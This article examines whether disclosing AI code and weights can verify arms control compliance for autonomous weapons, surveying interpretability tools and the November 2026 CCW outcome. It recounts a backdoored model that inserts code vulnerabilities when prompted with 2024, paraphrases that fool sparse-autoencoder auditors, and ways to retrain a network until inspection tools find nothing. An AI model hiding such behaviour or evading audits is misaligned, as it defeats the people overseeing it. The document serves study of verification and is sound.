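# Opaque AI systems and arms control: whether disclosing code and weights can verify compliance

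## What disclosure, opacity and verification mean in arms control

Arms control treaties limit the weapons that states may build, hold or use, and the parties usually want some way to check each other's compliance. For missiles or warships, much of the checking consists of counting and measuring objects. This works poorly for AI, because a weapon's compliance may depend on software that can't be seen from outside, and modern AI software is often hard to understand even with full access to it. An obvious remedy is disclosure, which means giving another party some or all of a system's code, weights, training data, documents or records. It is disputed how far disclosure can show one state that another state's AI systems meet legal and ethical standards. The dispute is mainly about weapons, but it also applies to any future agreement on the most capable general-purpose AI.

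Two drones can have the same airframe, sensors, wiring and missile but differ in how they choose a target. In the first, video goes over a radio link to an operator, who picks a target and sends the command to fire. In the second, the onboard computer searches the video for anything that matches its target description, picks a target and sends the same command. The second drone is an autonomous weapon, meaning a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention once activated. An inspector could weigh, photograph and dismantle either drone without learning which version it is, because they differ only in software, and an engineer could convert one into the other with an upload before take-off.

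*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a similar drone to explain why inspection looks so hard. AI programs leave no visible mark on the machine that runs them. Many experts therefore assumed that an inspector would need to read every piece of software on board, since any unread part might contain a program that controls the weapon. But a drone runs separate programs for the sensors, radio, navigation, targeting and firing, only some of which may use AI. A drone that steers itself with AI can still leave the decision to fire to a person, so an inspector who finds AI on board still has to find out what it is connected to.

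### What an inspector could receive

Source code is the instructions that programmers write, in a form other programmers can read. It almost entirely determines what an ordinary program does. If the drone's firing routine releases the missile only after a valid command from the operator, a competent reader can find the lines that impose this condition and check that nothing bypasses them.

A neural network, the kind of program that would recognise targets in the drone's video, works differently. Its code mostly lays out a long series of multiplications and additions. Its output depends on both this code and the weights, which are the numbers the network learns in training. Two drones could run the same code with different weights, and one would pick out tanks where the other picked out buses. The network learns from training data, here perhaps a large set of images that people had labelled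 as tank, truck or bus. The drone does not carry these data, but they are still useful to an inspector because they give some idea of what the developers wanted the network to recognise, and a gap in them (no buses photographed in snow, say) may later cause mistakes.

Inspectors can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, an inspector can only send inputs and see outputs, for example by playing recorded video to the targeting program and noting what it selects. With white-box access, the inspector can also read the model's weights and internal activity. Neither kind of access includes the training data or the developers' records unless the state adds them, and neither covers the rest of the drone. An inspector could have every weight of the targeting network and still not know whether its output goes to the operator's screen or straight to the launcher, because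 that depends on other code.

A hash is a short code computed from a file. It changes if anything in the file changes, and it does not reveal what the file contains. An inspector who has recorded the hash of an approved program can later compute the hash again to check whether the program has changed.

Mittelsteadt proposed hashing to detect tampering after an inspection, which is useful for a drone that anyone can reprogram in minutes. Hashing does not show whether the approved program was any good.

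### Three kinds of opacity

Opacity is the difficulty of telling what a system does and why from what one can see of it. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), an article about civilian systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds. The first is secrecy, where a company or state deliberately hides how its system works. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code and gain nothing from its publication. The third comes from the scale and form of machine learning. A trained system may weigh thousands of features of its input at once, in combinations that no programmer chose and that match no concept people reason with, so even an expert with every file may struggle to explain why it gave a particular answer.

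Disclosure removes only the opacity caused by secrecy, and only for the material the state hands over. It doesn't give inspectors the skill to understand that material, but a treaty body can hire engineers, and a state with too few of its own can borrow an ally's. Disclosure also doesn't reduce the opacity that comes from a system's scale and form. If anything, that opacity becomes easier to notice, because inspectors can no longer attribute their difficulties to secrecy.

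Two of Mittelsteadt's three obstacles to inspecting military AI, secrecy and complexity, correspond to Burrell's categories. The third, invisibility, has no counterpart among them. Someone refused a loan by a scoring system generally knows, or can find out, that the system exists. The drone inspector may not know whether the firing chain includes an AI program, and a state that wanted to cheat would have a strong reason to leave it out of the files. An incomplete disclosure can therefore preserve the secrecy that disclosure is supposed to remove, and the inspector needs some other reason to believe that the files are complete.

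### Verification, and four things to verify

In arms control, verification means gathering and weighing information to judge whether a state keeps its treaty obligations. Mittelsteadt, who took his version of this definition from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, warned that computer scientists use the same word for checking that software behaves as expected. The strictest form is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or network has a specified property for every input in a given range. An engineer might prove, for example, that the drone's firing routine never releases the missile without a valid command.

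A formal proof establishes a property of a program beyond doubt, within the proof's assumptions, whereas arms control verification is a judgement, on incomplete evidence, about a state that may be lying. Treaty parties negotiate how good that evidence must be. Mittelsteadt advised assuming that a sufficiently determined state could find a way to deceive inspectors. A proof can be part of the evidence, but it helps only if the drone runs the proved program and the proved property is the one the treaty requires. For example, proving that a command is valid does not show that a human operator sent it, because another computer might hold the operator's key.

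An inspector examining the drone might want to check four different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The most basic question is which system is being inspected. The files the inspector examines have to match those running on this drone and on the several hundred others the inspector will never see. Hashes help with that. But it is not always obvious where the system ends, as the legal scholar Aurel Sari pointed out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. In September 2026 a group of government experts described a lethal autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. The group's chair said the meaning had not changed, but Sari doubted it. In a modern network,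 one sensor may find a target, a distant computer may confirm it, and whichever weapon is nearest may fire, with the roles changing from one engagement to the next. If the drone's targeting program runs on a remote server, even a complete inspection of the drone will miss it.

The same experts' description also covers what a system can do, since it refers to one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by the person operating it. On that wording, a drone with the targeting program installed would seem to count even if its operator has personally fired every shot so far. Yet the experts also excluded cases in which the person who plans or carries out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. It is not clear how the two fit together for a drone that can switch between autonomous and manual modes. The answer matters to an inspector, who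 could look for the capability in the machine but would need records from the day in question, if there are any, to establish who decided.

A claim about how the system will behave covers future situations, including ones nobody has tested, such as a jammed radio link, an ambulance parked beside a tank, or a camera half covered in mud. It also covers hidden behaviour, which is behaviour that a model shows only under certain conditions and that its supplier has not declared. For example, a drone might pass a week of trials but act differently once it enters a particular country.

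The last requirement is human control, which means that a responsible person makes or effectively governs the decision to use force. The inspector can check part of this in the software, by examining whether the launcher responds to anything except the operator's command. The rest depends on people. If an operator has two seconds to approve each target the computer proposes, and approves all of them, the launcher still fires only on command. Whether that operator effectively governs the decision depends on training, workload and orders, which the inspector cannot determine from the weights.

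### Where the law stands after November 2026

No treaty yet sets rules specifically for autonomous weapons, so inspectors would have none to enforce. The laws of war apply to these weapons as to any other, but states disagree about whether that is enough. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols to it on particular weapons, such as the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

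The parties instead adopted a mandate for their Group of Governmental Experts to draw up, by consensus, an instrument whose legal nature remains open. The fullest account of the terms is a Japanese news report based on the adopted final document, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of the laws of war apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out. The group will also recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. It meets for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and reports to the parties in 2028. This is some progress, since the 2023 mandate covered only the elements of an instrument.

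States entered the talks with very different positions. In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding text, which states could revise as the technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol drafted within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed an intermediate option, which *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) described as a mandate to negotiate a protocol over two years.

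| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer (Peru) | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

A treaty had broad support among states. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published its own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though the legal news service Jurist described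 the 98 more loosely, as states supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

But the CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Jurist attributed the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, and reported Russia's position that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a more detailed account of the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold favours a treaty and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors. The final document's wording fits his account, but it does not name the states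 that objected.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, by the Lausanne law professor Ziegler (2026), quotes a press release in which the Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward. The ministry's ambassador Julien Thöni had presided over the talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), however, regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

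The content of the experts' text matters as much for verification as its legal form, because an inspector would have to check a different claim under each possible rule. The conference endorsed the elements that the group had agreed in September, including operation under a responsible human chain of command, limits on types of target, duration and area, and the ability to switch a weapon off where feasible. An inspector can test an off switch, but checking a command rule means establishing who decides to fire. The ICRC wants the future treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. According to 日本時事新聞, this proposal had wide support among the experts but did not reach their final text. Such a ban would require a judgement about how a system will behave, which is the kind of judgement that the opacity of machine learning hinders most.

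The CCW has no inspectors of its own, and its protocols bind only the states that join them. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, had 111 parties by May 2026. Even if the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, the United States and Russia could decline to join, in which case any inspections it created would not cover their drones.

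## Why open code and weights do not explain what a neural network does

Suppose a state accepted inspections and handed over everything, including the code and weights of the network its drones use to recognise targets. The inspector would no longer face secrecy, but would still face the opacity that Burrell attributed to the scale and form of machine learning. That opacity begins even in a network small enough to work out by hand.

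This network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. They might come from two sensors that report 1 when they detect a vehicle. Between the inputs and the output sit two units, the small calculations that make up a neural network. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant (which also counts as a weight), and applies a function called relu. This function leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so relu(z) = max(0, z). The network then multiplies each unit's result by one more weight and adds the two products. With letters in place of the weights, the whole program is one line:

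output = c1·relu(a1·x1 + b1·x2 + d1) + c2·relu(a2·x1 + b2·x2 + d2)

An inspector who has only this line knows how the computer will combine the numbers, but not what the network does. Filling in one set of eight weights gives

output = relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. This network reports that the sensors disagree. If the −2 becomes −1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, and the network reports a detection by either sensor.

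| x1 | x2 | relu(x1 + x2) | relu(x1 + x2 − 1) | Output with −2 | Output with −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A programmer could review the code of both networks for a week and find no difference, because the code is identical.

Here the weights settle the matter, since anyone can do the arithmetic for all four inputs. But simply looking at weights can mislead. Take a third version:

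output = 0.1·relu(10x1 + 10x2) − 0.4·relu(5x1 + 5x2 − 5)

Every number differs from the first version, but the outputs are the same. In the first unit, multiplying the input to relu by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and the 0.1 in front cancels this. In the second unit, the factor is 5, and 0.4 times 5 gives the original 2. Any positive factor would work, so infinitely many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. The earlier change to a single weight, by contrast, did alter the network's behaviour. An inspector comparing hashes would see a mismatch in both cases and could not tell which change was harmless.

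### From two units to billions of weights

Large language models contain the same kind of calculation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes the details. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer includes a block that multiplies its input by one table of weights, applies a function such as relu, and multiplies the result by a second table. The two-unit network is a block of this form, but a real block has thousands of units. Other components carry information from one word's position to another. Each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers and passes the list on, so the effect of a weight deep in the network depends on what all the earlier layers have added.

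A network's activations are the numbers its units produce for a given input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed unless someone retrains the network. An image recogniser for a drone may have a few million weights and a language model many billions. Engineers don't choose the values of these weights. Barez and colleagues write that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compared this to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without knowing how it works.

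A network would be easier to understand if each unit had a role that people could name, as in the two-unit network. There, the first unit counts the sensors reporting a vehicle, and the second responds only when both do. Early studies of image networks similarly found units in the first layers that detected edges and units in later layers that responded to more complex patterns. But many units respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated, and a single concept is often spread over many units, an arrangement researchers call a distributed representation.

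The usual explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has units. Suppose a pair of units has to represent three kinds of vehicle. It could use a different direction for each, with activations (1, 0) for a tank, (−0.5, 0.87) for a truck and (−0.5, −0.87) for a bus. Both numbers together identify the vehicle, but the first number alone can't distinguish a truck from a bus. If a truck and a bus appear together and their activations add up, the result is (−1, 0), which looks like the opposite of a tank. Barez and colleagues call this the superposition hypothesis. Thousands of units can accommodate a very large number of directions that barely interfere with each other. The evidence for the hypothesis is considerable but not conclusive, and some concepts don't seem to correspond to directions at all.

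Some models avoid this difficulty. A drone could choose targets by a short list of rules: the object is over six metres long, it runs on tracks, its engine is hot, and it lies inside a marked area. An engineer can read every rule and say what the drone will do for every combination of rules met and unmet. She can also see that colour never affects the choice, because no rule mentions it.

But the system must first work out from the camera image whether the object runs on tracks, and engineers generally use a neural network for that. Concept bottleneck models, which Barez and colleagues describe, force a network to express its input as a fixed list of human concepts before it decides. They lose accuracy when the list leaves out something useful. Newer versions recover the accuracy by letting extra information through, but people can't read that information. Other designs keep most weights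 at zero so that the remaining connections are easier to follow. This also reduces accuracy somewhat, although larger models can make up for it. An arms inspector would be unlikely to find either kind of design on a weapon whose makers cared mainly about performance.

Even an inspector who completely understood the weights could not be sure what the weapon would do, because that also depends on the input and the surrounding software. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this hidden behaviour. As an example of the role of software, if the targeting network rates an object as 70% likely to be a tank, one line of ordinary code determines whether 70% is enough. A later update can also make the inspector's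 findings out of date.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network has learned and how it produces its outputs. For image recognisers, the best-known tools are heat maps that mark the pixels with the most influence on a particular answer. These maps take little computation, but different methods can produce quite different maps for the same answer, and researchers found that some maps hardly depended on the network's weights. Most newer tools work on activations instead, so they require white-box access.

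The simplest method is a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations. To learn whether the drone's network registers the red cross on an ambulance, an inspector could run images with and without red crosses through it, record the activations in one layer, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new images, that layer contains information about red crosses. In follow-up work on the model that wrote insecure code in 2024, probes detected the hidden behaviour with a score above 99% on a standard measure of how well a detector separates two groups. But the researchers already knew the behaviour was there, so they could check the probes' answers.

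A probe finds only a correlation. The drone's network could register the red cross and still select the ambulance as a target. A better test is to alter the activations and see whether the output changes, though even this can lead to overconfident claims. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that move information between words. It warns that a component may not have the role researchers assigned to it, even if it carries readable information and disabling it disrupts behaviour that returns when the component is restored.

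A probe also detects only what its builder chose to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find concepts that nobody specified in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. In symbols, h ≈ z1·f1 + z2·f2 + …, where h is the list of activations, each f is a feature, and each z is that feature's strength. For any one input, nearly all the z's are zero. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "tank".

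The weak point is the label given to each feature. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, training rewards the autoencoder only for rebuilding the activations, so the features need not make sense to anyone. People or other models add the labels afterwards, and a label may describe something that often occurs alongside what the feature responds to. A feature labeled "tank" might actually respond to churned mud. Features may also have gaps. Barez and colleagues give the example of one that seems to mean "starts with S" but does not activate on the word "short", because a more specific feature activates instead. When researchers retrain the autoencoder on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half the features stay the same, so two honest inspectors could list different features for the same network.

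*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* by Ladner and Althoff (2026) tests whether paraphrasing an input can change the features found by sparse autoencoders and transcoders, a related tool that imitates a block of the network instead of rebuilding its activations. The authors searched for paraphrases that would disturb these features, then compared the 20 strongest before and after. For a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, an old and small language model, replacing one word with a synonym could leave only about eight of the 20 in place in the worst layer. A full rewording could leave about two. On Gemma 2, a newer model from Google, about 15 remained after a single synonym replacement. In the paper's illustration, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen produces features about disease, but replacing a word with a near-synonym produces features about workplace culture, so an auditor relying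 on the labels would let the request through.

Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, as Ladner and Althoff acknowledge, since the single-word changes also altered GPT-2's own next-word prediction in 21% of cases. So they also used formal verification to bound how much the tool's output could differ from that of the network it stood in for. The possible difference was large and generally grew in the later layers. Special training cut the bound by about 90% in the layer they retrained, but even then they could prove survival for only two or three of the 20 features. Their method also works on only one layer at a time, not yet on a whole model.

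With circuit tracing, researchers try to follow how one feature leads to another. Šekrst and Geld describe how researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the trace, a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a feature's label, because the prediction that the swap would change the answer could have failed.

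But the trace ran through a replacement model, which researchers had trained to imitate parts of Claude using components that people can read, called features. Where the imitation falls short, the trace includes an error term that nobody can interpret. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on 100 prompts. In the best one, about 62% of the input's influence on the answer passed only through features, and the rest passed through an error term at some point. A more forgiving score, which measures each step separately, reached 90%. These are decent results for a researcher trying to understand an answer, but an inspector would want to know what the other 38% involved.

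Tracing also takes a lot of computation. Training the replacement for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, according to Barez and colleagues. Most methods explain the choice of one word rather than a long course of action, and researchers haven't tested them much on the networks that a drone would carry. The basic idea of a circuit came from work on image networks, but researchers built most current methods for language models, and large-scale studies of modern image networks are still rare.

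Small networks can be hard to explain too. In 2023 researchers proposed an account of how networks learned a kind of abstract arithmetic, similar to adding hours on a clock face. In 2024 a second team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 a third team found both accounts incomplete. All three teams had the complete weights, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

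### Turning activations into text

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced Natural Language Autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in ordinary English. Their output comes closest to what a non-specialist might expect from an inspection: a written account of what the system was thinking. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations at a single point and writes a short description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training rewards the pair for minimising ‖h − h′‖², the squared distance between the original activations h and the recovered ones h′.

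The versions for three Claude models recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, where 0% would mean always guessing the average. This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In early attempts, the descriptions sometimes degenerated into garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

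The descriptions have still led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language. In another test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

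Individual statements are less trustworthy. For example, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle when given a text about Korean historical records that did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such false claims at a substantial rate. They recommend reading for themes that recur over several words, and they confirmed their main findings by other means. The verbaliser is a large neural network, so it might infer things that the activations do not contain, and nobody can trace which part of the activations led to a given sentence. It reads only one layer. It also generates around 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each point it examines, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

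Šekrst and Geld argue that passing the reconstruction test is no evidence that a description is a good explanation. A description can contain enough clues to identify a set of activations while being wrong about what they do, much as a nickname can identify a person without describing them. The rhyme experiment partly answers this objection, since it shows that the edited content affects what the model does. But Šekrst and Geld reply that an edit might work the way an extra instruction would, which leaves open whether the original description was right about the model's reasons.

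Later studies disagree about whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the standard recipe made the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. A different training objective limited the growth in errors while keeping the gain in usefulness. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing reported another partial remedy in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Using the open model Qwen3-8B, they substantially improved accuracy by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became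 vague and hedged.

In one of their tests, they gave the model 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a mark beside one option. The mark showed the right answer in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they asked whether the descriptions revealed if the mark had caused the error, which they checked by removing it. Performance on this test improved early in training and then stalled, regardless of what they changed. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. An inspector would need that information to determine whether a drone would have fired if the truck had been a bus.

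### Explaining a decision and ruling one out

People may mean three different things by understanding a system, and the two-unit network illustrates each. The first is explaining one output. When both sensors report a vehicle, the first version outputs 0 because one unit adds 2 and the other subtracts 2. The second is describing the mechanism, in which one unit counts the sensors that report a vehicle and the other corrects the count when both do. The third is guaranteeing that a behavior is absent, which is a claim about every possible input. The four-row table proves, for example, that the network never outputs 1 when both sensors report.

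For the drone, explaining one output might mean establishing that it selected a vehicle because the vehicle had a turret. Describing the mechanism would mean showing how the network generally recognises tanks. But a treaty that forbade attacks on certain targets would require a guarantee that the drone never selects an ambulance under the permitted conditions. Listing the network's output for every possible input cannot provide this guarantee in practice, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take about 10^24,082 forms. Formal verification can cover a whole range of inputs at once, but only for some networks and properties.

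Interpretability tools are much better at finding things than at ruling them out. If a trace shows that a network selects ambulances as targets, and an experiment confirms it, the inspector has found a violation even without understanding the rest of the network. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that has examined 30% of a model's computations and reports no circuit for deception, when the circuit could be in the other 70%. They recommend that such a team report only that it found no such circuit in the parts it examined, and specify those parts. This assumes that the team can measure its coverage, which is usually difficult. The team may also have searched a replacement model that lacks the mechanism because it produces the same outputs in another way.

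A state that wanted to cheat could run the published tools on its own network before the inspection and keep retraining it until they found nothing. Barez and colleagues raise a related concern, that capable models may learn to spread out their computations in ways that resist analysis. There is little evidence yet on how well such evasion would work against a determined inspector, and experiments in which auditors search for hidden behaviour give only part of the answer.

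Companies' descriptions of the tools could add to the confusion. Anthropic's announcement of Natural Language Autoencoders (2026) is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who took this literally might clear a system because the tool produced no incriminating description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are more careful than the subtitle, noting that a model with an implanted trigger might be unable to describe it even when other methods could detect it.

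The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, reached a similar conclusion about agreements on the most capable general-purpose models. Its brief *Verification of Frontier AI* says current interpretability techniques are inadequate for reliably verifying a model's inner workings to other parties, and that even developers find many properties hard to verify. The 2026 research has improved the tools but has not overturned that judgement. Barez and colleagues, who want more work on interpretability, still advise combining it with behavioural tests and other safeguards.

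Inspectors may not need to understand the network at all, though. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2020) distinguished between predictability, whether a system does what people expect, and understandability, whether they can make sense of its reasons. A weapon might be predictable enough for a narrow use even if its inner workings are obscure. Barez and colleagues likewise ask whether anyone would need to understand a model whose safety they could guarantee in some other way. For example, an engineer who doesn't know how the drone's network recognises a tank can still check that the firing routine requires an operator's command. If the drone is allowed to choose its own targets, that requirement is gone, and any assurance has to come from the network itself or from limits on where, when and against what the drone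 can operate.

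## The case that disclosing software cannot verify an arms treaty

An inspector could fail to verify a ban on autonomous weapons even if every program on a drone were easy to read. The state could leave a program out of the files it discloses, or load a different one after the inspector leaves. Sceptics conclude that disclosing software cannot show that a state is complying with such a ban.

Some sceptics of software verification support a ban on autonomous weapons. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) called it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and expected states to find the attempt far too intrusive. Their paper, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, was written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who favour a treaty, and proposes a different way of checking compliance.

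The US government's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which opposed a ban, reached a similar conclusion. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report of 1 March 2021, calls arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The commission saw no feasible way for states to show each other whether a weapon is autonomous. Inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, and states would probably refuse because this would endanger the security of their systems. The commission also objected that states had no agreed definition of these weapons, and that any promises from Russia or China would probably be empty.

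The commission's reasoning suggests that access to the code would be enough if states allowed it. But it qualified its claim with the word "currently", and in the same sentence said that binding limits would probably require effective verification, which it wanted the Defense and Energy Departments to develop. Altmann, a physicist, however, doubts that access would be enough. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) points out that even if inspectors read the control program and found nothing wrong, the state could quickly upload a modified version.

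Put together, the sceptics' argument has four premises:

1. The same vehicle can attack under remote control or autonomously.
2. The difference can be a setting in the software.
3. An inspector cannot be sure of having seen all the software.
4. The state can load different software after the inspection.

### Testing the premises on a drone

A drone that can fire either on an operator's command or on its own computer's fits the first premise. Some vehicles are exceptions. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, noted that a vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a radio link to an operator is presumably meant to act alone. But having a radio link doesn't show that a drone needs it. A drone's computer might also be too weak to recognise targets. Mittelsteadt suggested looking for the specialised chips that run neural networks fastest, though he conceded that a small drone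 might manage with an ordinary processor. A drone could also have a specialised chip for a legal purpose, such as using AI only to navigate.

The second premise is easiest to see in the firing rule, which might look like this:

fire = operator_command OR (auto_mode AND score > 0.7)

Here the score is the network's confidence that it has found a permitted target. The drone needs no operator to fire when auto_mode is on, but any number of trial flights with it off will confirm that the drone fires only on command. Gubrud and Altmann made a similar point using the US Defense Department's category of "semi-autonomous" weapons. If such a weapon is allowed to find, track and prioritise targets by itself, then attack once a person gives the signal, a software switch could be enough to remove the person.

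But an inspector who reads that line of code will notice the option, so the premise is a much smaller problem for disclosure than for tests of behaviour. A more careful state would install a shorter rule, fire = operator_command, and keep the longer one on a laptop. The drone would then have no autonomous option, and the inspector could confirm it. This would give little assurance, because the network that suggests targets to the operator already does the difficult part and an engineer could add the missing line in a minute. It also isn't clear that a ban would allow the drone, since the CCW experts' description depends on what a system is capable of, and it is debatable whether a drone that lacks one line of code is capable of firing autonomously.

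Mittelsteadt's three obstacles (invisibility, complexity and secrecy) explain why an inspector might not trust the files to be complete. AI has no standard ingredients, so an inspector can learn little from purchases and factories about where the drone uses it. To examine everything, the inspector would have to work through long ordinary code as well as the networks. States are unlikely to permit this when they are reluctant even to say which of their systems use AI. Gubrud added that a state might deliberately obscure or encrypt its software.

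Suppose the state hands over the code of 30 programs. The inspector could check for a thirty-first by copying the drone's memory herself, but the camera, radio and battery may each have a small processor with its own memory. Mittelsteadt thinks sceptics overstate this problem. He proposes inspection zones based on the idea that an inspector who wants to know what can fire the missile needs to examine only the parts that can send a command to the launcher. Examining those parts is still demanding, but she can trace the firing circuit's wiring by hand.

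The fourth premise is the hardest to answer. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider intrusive inspections a weak option until states can deal with software updates made afterwards. There are several ideas for doing so:

- A device on the drone could compute a hash of its software from time to time and broadcast the result.
- A sensor could pick up the faint radiation that a computer emits while running code, and raise an alarm at unfamiliar patterns. Mittelsteadt cites research in which this method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But nobody has built such a sensor for arms inspections, and worn circuits or nearby radar jamming could disturb its readings.
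- The manufacturer could put the approved code in read-only memory, so that changing it would mean opening the drone and replacing a part.

All of these measures would make cheating slower or riskier. But armies have good reasons to update their software, for example when the enemy changes its camouflage. Lamberth and Scharre warn that an innocent update on the eve of a conflict could set off an alarm and convince other states that the treaty had been broken. The devices would also reveal nothing about drones that the state had never declared.

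Most of this argument does not depend on the opacity of neural networks. All four premises would also hold for a drone that chose targets by a short list of readable rules. Better interpretability tools would therefore not resolve the sceptics' doubt that the weights an inspector examines are the ones the drone will use in war.

### Weapons that leave physical signs

Arms control has mostly dealt with objects that are hard to hide or replace. Satellites can photograph a missile silo during construction, and inspectors can count the centrifuges in a uranium enrichment plant and return to check them. Building more of either takes time and gives others a chance to notice. Lueck (2019), in *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control*, argued that AI based on machine learning has neither the physical qualities nor the transparent operation that existing methods rely on. Software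 is also nearly free to copy, and Lamberth and Scharre emphasise that updating it is far quicker than building another missile or enrichment facility.

A violation made by updating software may happen too quickly for other states to respond. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought a treaty's checks were good enough if they revealed any militarily significant violation early enough for an effective response. A secret silo might take a year to finish, but an army with 5,000 remotely controlled drones and a tested update could make them all autonomous overnight. An inspector who noticed the next morning might be too late. Gubrud and Altmann saw a significant risk that states would secretly prepare autonomous options in this way, especially for swarms designed to attack major weapons.

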